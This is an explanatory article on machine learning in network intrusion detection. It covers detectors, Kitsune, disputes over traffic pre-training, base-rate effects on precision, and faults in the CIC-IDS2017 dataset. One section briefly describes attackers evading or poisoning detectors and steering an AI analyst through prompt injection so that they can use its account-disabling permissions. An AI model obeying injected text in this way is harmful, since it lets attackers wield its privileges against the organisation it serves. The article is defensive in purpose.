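# Securing machine learning used for network defence

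## How a network is defended and where machine learning comes in

An intrusion detection system (IDS) uses sensors and software to watch a computer network for attacks. The sensors record activity, and a detector labels that activity as malicious or benign, or scores how unusual it is. If the activity is labelled malicious, or its score crosses a threshold that someone has set, the system raises an alert, which is a record of activity that may be an attack and needs a decision. Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools for investigating alerts and responding to them.

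*Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) traces intrusion detection to James Anderson in the early 1980s and then to Dorothy Denning, whose 1987 paper set out one of the earliest functional designs. Denning proposed searching audit records, the logs a computer keeps of who did what, for abnormal behaviour. Her model did not depend on a particular make of computer or type of attack, which made it easy for later designers to build on. It works only if an intruder uses a system differently from its rightful users, so an attacker who can imitate their behaviour can evade it.

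Early network defence systems used rules and simple statistics. Trained models now do part of the detection, and language models read alerts and logs. Some organisations also let software disconnect a machine from the network before anyone has reviewed the case. An attacker can try to deceive any of these models, and software that can act on a network also raises the question of how much control it should have.

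### One event, from sensor to response

The running example is an invented company. Its network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines, with details such as its duration, packet count and byte count. The company has 2,000 workstations and one account directory, a database of every employee's account and its permissions. It also has an AI analyst, a language model that reads alerts and logs and produces a verdict, a summary or a recommended action. An automated response tool can isolate a workstation or disable an account without prior human approval.

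At 2:10 one morning, an attacker using an employee's stolen password begins copying invoices from a workstation in the accounts department to an outside server. No machine in the company has contacted that server before.

A sensor near the firewall reads the packets and condenses them into one flow record, which shows that the connection lasted forty minutes and sent three gigabytes out, with very little coming back. Ordinary fixed software does this, though a person decided where to put the sensor and what it keeps. Software on the workstation logs which program opened the connection and which files that program read.

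The detector next compares the traffic with fixed rules that describe known attack patterns. It finds no match, because the attacker is using a standard file-transfer program. A trained model then takes the numbers in the flow record and returns a score of 0.93 out of 1. This is above the threshold of 0.9 that someone in the SOC had set, so the detector raises an alert.

An alert typically contains only basic information, so whoever receives it has to go back to the system for the rest, according to Scarfone and Mell (2007) in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Part of that work is correlation, which means matching events from several sensors by a shared feature, such as a network address. Many SOCs do this with security information and event management (SIEM) software, which imports logs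 from many sources and links them. Here, a fixed rule links the flow to the workstation's log entries and to a sign-in from an unfamiliar location.

Someone then has to triage the alert, which means making the first decision on whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the example, the AI analyst reads the joined records and recommends escalation, and a person on the night shift agrees. Having a model read the records is attractive because of the volume of alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated.

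*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners by the security training company SANS, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. These figures count both well-established traffic classifiers and analysts' private use of chatbots, so they are little help in estimating how many SOCs have handed triage to a model. Crowley worries that individual, unorganised use produces "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge."

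After the night-shift analyst confirms the theft, a fixed rule in the response tool isolates the workstation and disables the stolen account. Scarfone and Mell's guide already covers software that blocks attacks automatically. These intrusion prevention systems detect attacks and can also end a connection, block an account or address, reconfigure a firewall, or remove an infected attachment from an email and deliver the rest. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) explains that administrators could usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert. A SOC could therefore reserve automatic blocking for the alerts it trusted most. The trigger used to be a pattern that a person wrote and could read, but it may now be a model's score or a language model's verdict.

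John Hubbard, in a post for SANS, describes the work of every security operations centre (SOC) as collecting data, detecting, triaging, investigating and responding. When the SOC uses a trained detector, the results of investigations also feed back into detection. If an analyst closes a case as a real attack, that label joins the training data, and the next version of the detector learns from it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that models need retraining because what counts as normal changes over time, a problem known as concept drift, and a fixed model starts to make wrong predictions. Some systems retrain when they measure drift. Retraining on recent data at regular intervals is simpler and takes fewer resources. With either method, anyone who can influence the traffic or the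 labels can influence what the next version learns.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Signature detection compares activity with the patterns of known attacks. In an example from Scarfone and Mell, a signature looks for an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. The method raises few false alarms where attacks are well defined, and it takes little computation because it only compares strings of text. But it examines each packet or log entry separately. It doesn't pair a web server's refusal with the request that caused it, for instance, so it misses an attack made up of several steps if no single step is incriminating. Encryption and encoding also hide known patterns, according to *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of defensive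 techniques.

Anomaly detection starts from a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. The software builds the profile over a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks. It might find that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, and later raise an alert when the share is far higher. This method can detect attacks that no one has seen before. For example, it may flag a machine with a new infection because the machine is sending thousands of emails.

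Anomaly detection raises false alarms. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If it did not run during the training period, its first run afterwards looks like an attack. Analysts also find it hard to work out why an anomaly alert arose, and therefore whether it is right. If an intruder was already active during the training period, the profile counts the intrusion as normal. Constantly updating the profile keeps it current, but a patient attacker can then increase the malicious activity so slowly that the profile comes to count it as normal too.

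A less familiar method, stateful protocol analysis, checks traffic against a vendor's description of how a protocol should behave. If the protocol limits usernames to 20 characters, for example, the software flags one with 1,000. This method needs no training on the particular network, but it misses any attack that follows the protocol's rules, as the invoice thief's does.

Machine learning is used in more than one of these methods. elShehaby and Matrawy say that researchers adopted it to fix the poor accuracy of anomaly detection, and many models learn a baseline from mostly benign traffic. Others learn from examples people have labelled as attack or benign. These models are closer to signatures because they generalise from known attacks. They may catch the renamed file, but they are not guaranteed to catch an attack unlike any in their training data. Most products already combined several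 methods in 2007.

NIST published a draft revision of Scarfone and Mell's guide in 2012 but never finalised it, and later retired the draft because the comments received no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threat models. On signatures and profiles, the original guide is still consistent with Liu and colleagues' 2026 account. It is a weaker authority on attacks against trained models, because most of that research came later.

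### Watching the network and watching the machines

A network sensor monitors the traffic that crosses one point, usually near a firewall or another boundary. One sensor can cover hundreds of machines, including those on which nobody can install software. It cannot detect what happens inside a machine, and encryption hides much of what passes between machines. The sensor can still keep flow records, which show which machines communicated, for how long and how much data they exchanged. Some systems use only these records to look for unusual patterns on the internal network.

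Host monitoring software runs on the machine itself and tracks processes, system logs, file access and configuration changes. In the example, the network sensor shows that three gigabytes left the building, but only the workstation's log shows that they were invoices. Scarfone and Mell call this software an "agent". This is different from an AI agent, which is a language model that can call tools to act on systems.

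Practitioners tend to favour monitoring on the host. According to CXO Insight Middle East's *SANS 2025 SOC survey exposes critical gaps* (2025), 85% of analysts said that alerts from endpoints, meaning workstations and servers, drive their response. In the 2026 survey, respondents were more satisfied with endpoint detection and response tools than with any other technology. But only 45% of respondents fully or partially monitor nontraditional assets such as industrial equipment and connected devices, and a network sensor may be the only way to monitor many of those. Scarfone and Mell recommend combining both kinds of monitoring in most environments, and nothing in the newer surveys contradicts this advice.

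Neither kind automatically covers the directory of accounts. In a comment printed with Crowley's survey, the SANS instructor Maxim Deweerdt says that most teams he works with have engineered their endpoint coverage but only assumed that they have identity coverage. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the example of the invoice thief, who broke nothing and signed in with a valid password.

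### Counting the errors

A true positive is an alert on a malicious event, and a false positive is an alert on a benign one. A false negative is a malicious event that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are true positives, and recall is the share of malicious events that raise an alert.

Suppose the example network's detector flags 1,200 flows in a day, and 800 of them are malicious. Its precision is 800 out of 1,200, or 67%. Since the day held 1,000 malicious flows, its recall is 80%, and 200 got through. The SOC could lower the threshold. Perhaps the detector then catches 950 of the 1,000, but flags 5,000 flows to do so, and precision falls to 19%. Someone now has 4,050 false alarms to clear away in exchange for 150 more catches. (Plain accuracy is no help in choosing, because with one malicious flow in ten thousand a detector that never raised an alert would be right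 99.99% of the time.)

Adjusting a system in this way is called tuning, and no setting removes both kinds of error. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and investigate more alerts. This works only if someone has time to investigate, which is doubtful given Fuchs's figures.

### What an attacker wants and knows

An attacker's most obvious goal is to make the defending model miss an attack. The attacker can do this by evasion, altering the attack so that the trained detector labels it benign, or by poisoning, corrupting the data or feedback from which the detector learns. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classes both as integrity violations, in which the model produces the predictions that suit the attacker.

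An attacker may instead want a flood of false alarms, to bury one real alert or to wear the team down until it switches the detector off. This comes closest to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, which denies people timely and reliable use of a system. Here the SOC stops functioning, though the detector may still be running normally.

Attackers can also benefit from extracting information about a model or its training data, which NIST calls privacy compromise. An attacker with a copy of a detector can test attacks against it in private, and the training data may describe the network. Defenders faced a similar problem before they had trained models. Radack warned in 2007 that attackers target detection systems for the host configurations and known vulnerabilities stored in them.

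An attacker may also want the model's permissions. These matter much more for an AI agent that can disable accounts than for a detector that only returns a score, which has almost none. An attacker who can steer the agent can use its permissions without stealing a password. One way to steer it is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction even though the text came from an untrusted source.

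How difficult an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's design and training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features of a flow the detector uses but not how it weights them.

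NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces a system offers ordinary users. elShehaby and Matrawy partly disagree in the case of network detectors. An outsider who sends traffic past an IDS never sees its score or label, and so cannot use attacks that rely on repeated queries. The outsider can only alter traffic blindly, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the target.

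The objection is strong for a passive detector that reports only to the SOC, but weaker for a system that acts on what it detects. If the company's response tool isolates a workstation within seconds of a suspicious transfer, the intruder learns the detector's verdict and loses only one workstation. The objection is also weaker when many organisations run the same product, since an attacker may be able to buy a copy and query it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 38% of respondents to the 2026 survey use vendors' AI tools without customising them. That figure covers AI tools of every sort, so it is only weak evidence of how many detectors are identical.

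### Credentials, permissions and roles

A credential is what a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as the password that the invoice thief stole. A permission is the right to do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as reading the sign-in log. Anyone who uses a stolen credential gets every permission of the account it belongs to.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. An AI analyst that summarises alerts needs to read logs but not delete them. The principle was familiar in intrusion detection well before language models. Scarfone and Mell advise a separate account for each user and administrator of a detection system, and they describe products with one console for configuring sensors and another only for monitoring. An AI agent needs its own identity before the same principle can be applied to it.

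How long a tool holds a permission also matters. A standing privilege is a permission held all the time, rather than granted for a single task and then withdrawn. If the response tool has a standing privilege to disable accounts, an attacker who takes over the tool can disable them even when there is no incident to respond to.

An administrative role is a set of permissions that lets its holder change other accounts, security settings or many machines at once. The person who can reset any password in the company's directory holds one. By this definition, the response tool does too, because it can isolate any of 2,000 workstations and disable any account, though the people who installed it may not have thought of it as an administrator. The AI analyst's own account may only allow it to read logs. But if the company drops the night-shift check and lets the tool carry out whatever the analyst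 recommends, the analyst can in effect use the tool's administrative role.

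## How a detector turns traffic into a verdict

A detector takes a list of numbers as input, so software must first convert the packets into numbers. It starts by grouping them into flows, which are sets of packets that share the same pair of addresses, pair of port numbers and protocol. A port number identifies which program on a machine a packet is for. When the exchange ends, or no packets arrive for a set time, the software calculates the flow's features, which are the measurements the detector will use.

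The table gives invented features for two flows on the example company's network. One comes from an employee's browser loading a web page. The other is part of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports on a machine to find out which programs are listening.

| Feature | Web page | Port scan |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 4.2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Packets sent | 38 | 1 |
| Packets received | 112 | 1 |
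| Bytes sent | 6,080 | 60 |
| Bytes received | 134,400 | 60 |
| Connection fully set up | Yes | No |
| Ports tried on the same target in the past minute | 1 | 412 |

By itself, the scanning flow looks like a failed connection, which is common on a healthy network. The number in the last row reveals the scan. To produce it, the software had to count across hundreds of flows from the same machine, and someone had to decide in advance that the count was worth keeping. Practitioners call this work feature engineering. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes the dependence on it as a major limitation of traditional machine learning. Deep neural networks can learn their own features, which is one reason researchers have turned to them.

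### Decision trees and random forests

In supervised classification, a model learns from examples that people have labelled. One of the simplest models is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Training software builds the tree by searching for the test that best separates benign flows from malicious ones. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of benign flows. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with only one label.

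Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled flows, half of them scans, and the software tests whether the sender tried more than 20 ports. The answer is yes for 450 scans and 10 benign flows, and no for 50 scans and 490 benign flows. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.11, down from 0.5. The software compares many features and cut-off points, keeps the best test, and repeats the search within each group.

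A person can read a small tree to see why it flagged a flow, but a large tree tends to memorise its training data. A random forest reduces this memorisation by combining many trees, each built from a random sample of the flows and limited to a random set of features at each test. The trees make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. If 93 of 100 trees label a flow malicious, the flow's score is 0.93. The company's detector could have scored the stolen invoices this way.

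Random forests do well when the training data contains enough examples of each attack. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest reached 99.98% accuracy, but its F1 score was zero on ARP spoofing, in which one machine on a local network impersonates another. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The dataset had six examples of that attack, and two neural networks did little better, with F1 scores of 4% and 10%.

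Even a large set of examples may not be enough if they come from a different network. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a random forest with 97% precision and 97% recall on benchmark flows. The forest did poorly in live laboratory sessions, where most of the useful detection came from Suricata, an open-source IDS that matches signatures.

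### Kitsune and learning what is normal

Labelling traffic is slow and expensive, and no one can collect examples of every attack in advance. The detector in *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains only on traffic assumed to be benign. It is small enough to run on a cheap router and scores each packet as it arrives instead of waiting for a flow to finish.

Kitsune uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The narrow layer prevents simple copying, so each network has to learn regularities in its training data. It reconstructs similar data well and unfamiliar data badly.

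**Running statistics.** A request to open a connection may be ordinary or one of millions in a flood, so classifying a packet requires context. For each stream of packets, Kitsune keeps a count, a sum of the packet sizes and a sum of their squares. It can calculate the average and spread of the sizes from these totals without storing any packets. Before adding a new packet, it multiplies the old totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the number of seconds since the stream's last packet and λ sets how quickly the old totals decay.

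For example, suppose λ is 1 and a 1,400-byte packet arrives one second after a 100-byte packet. The count falls from 1 to 0.5 and the sum from 100 to 50. Adding the new packet makes them 1.5 and 1,450, so the running average is 967 bytes, compared with 750 for a plain average.

Kitsune calculates 23 statistics over each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which makes 115 features. These features describe the sender's overall traffic and its traffic with this receiver, including the gaps between packets. Every new address needs its own totals, so an attacker could exhaust the router's memory by sending packets from random addresses. Mirsky and colleagues recommend limiting the number of stored totals.

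During training, the software puts features that rise and fall together into small groups, up to a maximum size that the user chooses. Each group gets its own small autoencoder. This takes much less computation than one large network. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, 35 small autoencoders raised the speed from about 1,000 packets a second to 5,400.

**Reconstruction error.** Each autoencoder measures how far its output is from its input, using the root mean squared error (RMSE):

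RMSE = √( ((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the input features, y₁ to yₙ are their reconstructions, and n is the number of features. Suppose a group has three features on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary packet with the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 might be reconstructed as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, an error of 0.06. An attack packet with the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 might be reconstructed as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an error of 0.42.

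A final autoencoder takes the errors from all the groups as input, and its reconstruction error is the packet's score. Because it has learned how the groups' errors normally relate, it can give a high score when two errors that usually rise together stop doing so.

In the simplest version, the software records the largest score in training, φ, and raises an alert when a later score reaches a threshold of φ × β. The user sets β at 1 or more. A higher β produces fewer false alarms but misses attacks whose traffic is only slightly unusual. A single packet with an unusually high score during training can also push φ too high. To avoid this, the user can fit a probability distribution to the training scores and alert only on scores that would be very rare under that distribution.

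Mirsky and colleagues measured how many attacks Kitsune caught when it wrongly flagged one benign packet in a thousand. At the same rate, the example company's 10 million daily flows would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

Kitsune was tested on nine attacks, eight against a network of surveillance cameras and one on a small network of household devices. It beat the other methods that learn from one packet at a time, and came close to methods that could go through the whole dataset repeatedly. It also beat one of those methods at detecting a physical wiretap. It trained on the first million packets each time, which spanned between 8 and 52 minutes. That may be long enough for cameras, which send steady video, but it would be far too short for an office with 2,000 workstations, where traffic on the last day of the month may look unlike any other day's.

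### Unusual behaviour by an account

The same idea works on sign-in records. Software builds a profile of each account from its usual hours, places, devices and servers, and may also compare the account with those of people in similar jobs. An employee who signs in at 9:00 and again at 9:40 from a city 3,000 kilometres away would have had to travel at 4,500 kilometres an hour, which practitioners call "impossible travel".

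It isn't proof of theft, because the employee may have switched on a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes her traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Behavioural detectors therefore often combine several weak signs into one score. The invoice thief's unfamiliar location, night-time sign-in and new server each have an innocent explanation, but the three together are much harder to explain. A thief who controlled the employee's own workstation during office hours would leave fewer signs.

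### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides most of the content that signatures match, but a detector can still use features such as packet size and timing, as *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) points out. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the usual encryption for websites, leaves the addresses, the length of each encrypted record and parts of the opening exchange visible.

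However, these details may reflect how someone collected the data more than the traffic itself, in which case a model that relies on them has learned a shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of a timestamp field that identifies a mobile app in one dataset but is useless on networks that randomise timestamps or turn them off.

### Models pre-trained on raw traffic

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing features. They pre-train a large neural network on unlabelled traffic by hiding some of the bytes and training the network to fill them in, then fine-tune it on a labelled dataset. ET-BERT, one of the best-known examples, adapts the design of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. ET-BERT reports accuracy as high as 98%. Most of this work aims to identify the application or website behind encrypted traffic, but the same models could supply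 features to an attack detector.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, doubted these results because well-encrypted bytes look random, so a model cannot work out a hidden byte from its neighbours. They suspected the fault lay in how earlier researchers had split their data. Many had shuffled individual packets into training and test sets, so packets from one flow ended up in both. Because packets in a flow carry sequence numbers that are close together, a model could use them to match a test packet to a flow from its training data and reuse that flow's label. This method fails on a live network, where every flow is new.

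Zhao and colleagues therefore kept all the packets of each flow on one side of the split. They also ran a version with the pre-trained network frozen, so only a small classifier on top of it could learn from the labels. If pre-training had taught the network anything useful, the frozen version should still work. The table shows how often each model correctly identified which of 120 websites a packet belonged to. Pcap-Encoder is their own model, trained to read packet headers and ignore encrypted content.

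| Model | Packets shuffled, whole model fine-tuned | Flows kept apart, whole model fine-tuned | Flows kept apart, pre-trained part frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

ET-BERT with random values in place of its pre-trained weights still reached 97.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on the shuffled packets. This was nearly the same as before, so pre-training had contributed almost nothing. Simple models did better than any of the large ones. LightGBM, which combines decision trees, had an F1 of 82%, compared with 69% for the fine-tuned Pcap-Encoder. But LightGBM's F1 fell to 41% without IP addresses, so about half of its score came from recognising particular servers.

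The results damage the claims about pre-training, but they don't show that large traffic models never work. Zhao and colleagues trained on small, balanced samples, and ET-BERT improved when they restored its original proportions of training data. netFound is designed for whole flows, and it reached 91% on them after fine-tuning. The frozen models also all scored above 97% at separating malware from benign programs. This is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because the malware ran in controlled environments and the task may have been too easy.

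### The dispute in 2026

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Shortcut in Generalization*, keeping all flows started by the same machine on one side of the split. YaTC's F1 fell from 78% to 23% on a dataset of VPN traffic. On the dataset with the malware, it fell from 99% to 75%, while a simple linear classifier's fell from 98% to 74%. A SOC that bought the larger model because of its original scores would have gained about one percentage point over the linear classifier on that dataset.

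Yu and colleagues also found a problem with detecting shortcuts by removing a field only at test time, because the model then has to deal with both missing information and an unfamiliar kind of input. Zhao and colleagues had randomised the sequence numbers and timestamps only at test time, and ET-BERT fell from 97% to 20%. When they removed the same fields from the training data too, it reached 52%. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A neural network fell from 94% to 50% when the researchers hid more header fields at test time, and recovered to 91% after retraining without them. A model's score after retraining is the fairer measure of how much it needs a field.

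In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial defence of pre-training. They accept that leaked information inflated earlier scores, and their measurements confirm that encrypted bytes contain almost no pattern to learn. But they argue that the unencrypted parts do contain a pattern, which earlier models used badly. To test this, they scrambled packet contents in each flow. Scrambling the first packet, where part of the TLS opening exchange is still readable, cut accuracy from 90% to 61%. Scrambling the next four, which are mostly encrypted, cut it only to 89%.

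AlignTraffic is a model that predicts single bytes and combines two networks that process the same traffic differently. With flows kept apart and addresses hidden, it had an F1 of 89% on the 120 websites, compared with 59% for the best simple model. So pre-training can help when a model is given the start of a flow. On single packets from the same dataset, AlignTraffic scored 25% and the simple model 64%. On traffic from Tor, which wraps connections in further layers of encryption, AlignTraffic scored only 26%.

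The frozen test still matters for intrusion detection, because *NetVAD* (2026) uses netFound's frozen features to model benign traffic. Hardware cost matters too. AlignTraffic takes 63 milliseconds to process a sample, or about 16 samples a second if it handles them one at a time, while the example company averages 116 flows a second. Several processors in parallel could keep up, but a random forest could do the job on much cheaper hardware.

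### Models in commercial products

Vendors generally publish less about their detectors than researchers do. Microsoft, for example, has documented which sign-in properties its Entra ID Protection service compares with a user's history, such as the address, location and device, but not exactly how it calculates the resulting risk level. A customer can therefore learn what kind of behaviour may cause an alert but cannot reproduce the verdict. By contrast, Mirsky and colleagues released Kitsune's source code, so anyone can test it on their own traffic.

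Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that information. Liu, Mao and colleagues, two of whom work at Huawei, also compared AlignTraffic with what they call an industrial baseline, using private traffic from 165 applications. The baseline was right 92% of the time, but its F1, averaged equally over the applications, was 42% because it did well on the common applications and badly on many of the rare ones. A buyer who knew only the accuracy figure would miss this, and outsiders can't check either figure without the data.

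### How retraining works

Periodic retraining builds a new model from recent flows and closed cases. The SOC should compare the new model with the old one on traffic from after the training period, since that is closest to the traffic the new model will score. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* proposes this procedure for its random forest, with a final test on later local traffic before the model affects alert priority. The SOC also has to recheck the threshold, because a threshold of 0.9 may produce many more alerts with the new forest than with the old one.

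Continuous retraining changes the model slightly after each packet or flow. During its training phase, for example, Kitsune adjusts its autoencoders once for each packet and then discards the packet. Once the training period set by the user ends, the model stays fixed.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that Kitsune could keep learning if it scored each packet first and learned only from those with low scores. This would keep obvious attacks out of the training data, but not gradual ones. It would also make the model slow to accept legitimate changes. If the company installed a new backup system, its traffic might score too high for the model to learn from, and the alarms would continue until a person approved the traffic.

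## Why good test scores do not carry over to live networks

Attacks are usually far more common in a test dataset than on a real network. Because of this difference alone, a detector with excellent test scores can overwhelm a SOC with false alarms, even if the researchers made no mistakes in the test.

### How the base rate limits precision

The base rate, b, is the share of flows that are malicious. On the example company's network it is 1,000 out of 10 million, or 0.0001. Recall is r. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of benign flows that raise an alert. It is easy to confuse f with the share of alerts that are false.

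Out of N flows, N × b are malicious, and the detector flags r × N × b of them. The other N × (1 − b) are benign, and it flags f × N × (1 − b) of those. N cancels out of the precision calculation, which leaves a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the company's detector has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 990 of the 1,000 malicious flows, but it also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 benign ones, so only 9% of its alerts are real. In a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, 99.9% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

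The table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 91% |

To reach 90% precision, the company needs a false-positive rate of about 0.0011%, or one false alarm for every 91,000 benign flows. Better recall would barely help. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching all 1,000 attacks would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

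Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small site that writes a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were malicious. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would then learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one.

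Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was subjective, though the formula isn't in dispute. The result also depends on what one counts. A port scan may produce hundreds of malicious flows, which software can group into one case for the analyst. A second test also improves precision. If the company ran its 10,989 alerts through another test with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 980 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, a precision of 91%. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag any large transfer at night, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

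### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it had worked well for tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam. They argued that intrusion detection is a different kind of problem.

One reason is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, so its training data must cover almost everything normal. This limitation still applies to detectors like Kitsune, but it applies less to a random forest trained on labelled attacks.

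Errors also do more harm in network defence than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm wastes a SOC analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do far more damage. False alarms can do more harm now than in 2010, because they can lead software to disconnect a working machine.

Sommer and Paxson's complaint about the shortage of training data still partly applies. Network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely publish it, and in 2010 many researchers still relied on simulated datasets from the late 1990s. Researchers now have newer datasets, but these are often simulated too. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that in 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem.

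Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what its users need to know. The detector flags unusual traffic, but the analyst has to decide whether it is an attack. The answer may depend on local policy, since file sharing that a bank forbids may be normal at a university. A better model cannot close this gap without information about the policy.

Normal traffic also varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods. A threshold that works for one hour may produce many false alarms in the next. Traffic still varies, although encryption and cloud services have changed its mix since 2010.

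The last premise is that sound evaluation is unusually difficult, partly because good data is scarce and partly because attackers adapt. Later research has given this premise much more support. Despite these problems, Sommer and Paxson did not reject machine learning for intrusion detection. They advised researchers to target a narrow type of attack and to find out why a detector works, as well as how often.

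### Faults in a standard dataset

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017 to address the shortage of good data. The institute simulated an office network, ran common attacks against it and published more than 2.8 million labelled flows. Many researchers then used the dataset without checking it. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the original packets and the program that had turned them into flows, and found errors at almost every stage of the dataset's creation.

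A machine sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending data, and the connection closes only after both sides have done so. The program wrongly ended the flow at the first FIN, so the packets that followed became a separate flow, usually only two packets long, with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack categories. A detector could therefore be credited with detecting an attack when it had recognised only the normal end of a connection.

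The labels were also unreliable. The creators labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a set period, whatever it contained. As a result, most of the flows in two categories of web attack carried no data from the attacker. After a flood of requests knocked out a web server, later connections that failed were also labelled as attacks. The program sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination too, so attack traffic could be labelled benign.

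One of the attacks failed because DoS Hulk, a tool meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, sent the server requests to close them instead. The published files also included addresses and timestamps, which a model can use as shortcuts.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records. Their random forest then scored higher than any earlier result that they knew of on this data, so the errors had been lowering scores overall rather than inflating them. A buyer can learn almost nothing from a difference of half a percentage point between two models on the original data, because a quarter of the flows were leftover fragments of connections. Even the corrected data covers only one simulated office.

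Other researchers have found further faults. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated and out-of-order packets, and attacks that were not labelled as attacks. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* extends the criticism to the 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Engelen and colleagues had also found the problem with leftover flows in that dataset.

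### Leakage between training and testing

A test should measure how well a model performs on traffic it has not seen. Leakage occurs when training includes information from the test data or information that nobody would have in practice.

Suppose the example company collects 1,000 nearly identical flows from one port scan and 250 flows from other attacks that have little in common. It shuffles them and keeps a fifth of each group for testing, which gives 200 scan flows and 50 others. The detector has already trained on the other 800 scan flows, so it catches all 200 in the test set. It catches only 20 of the 50 others. Its overall recall is 220 out of 250, or 88%, but its recall on attacks without near-copies in the training data is 40%. The company would do better to put all the scan flows in either the training set or the test set, as Zhao and colleagues did with the packets of each flow.

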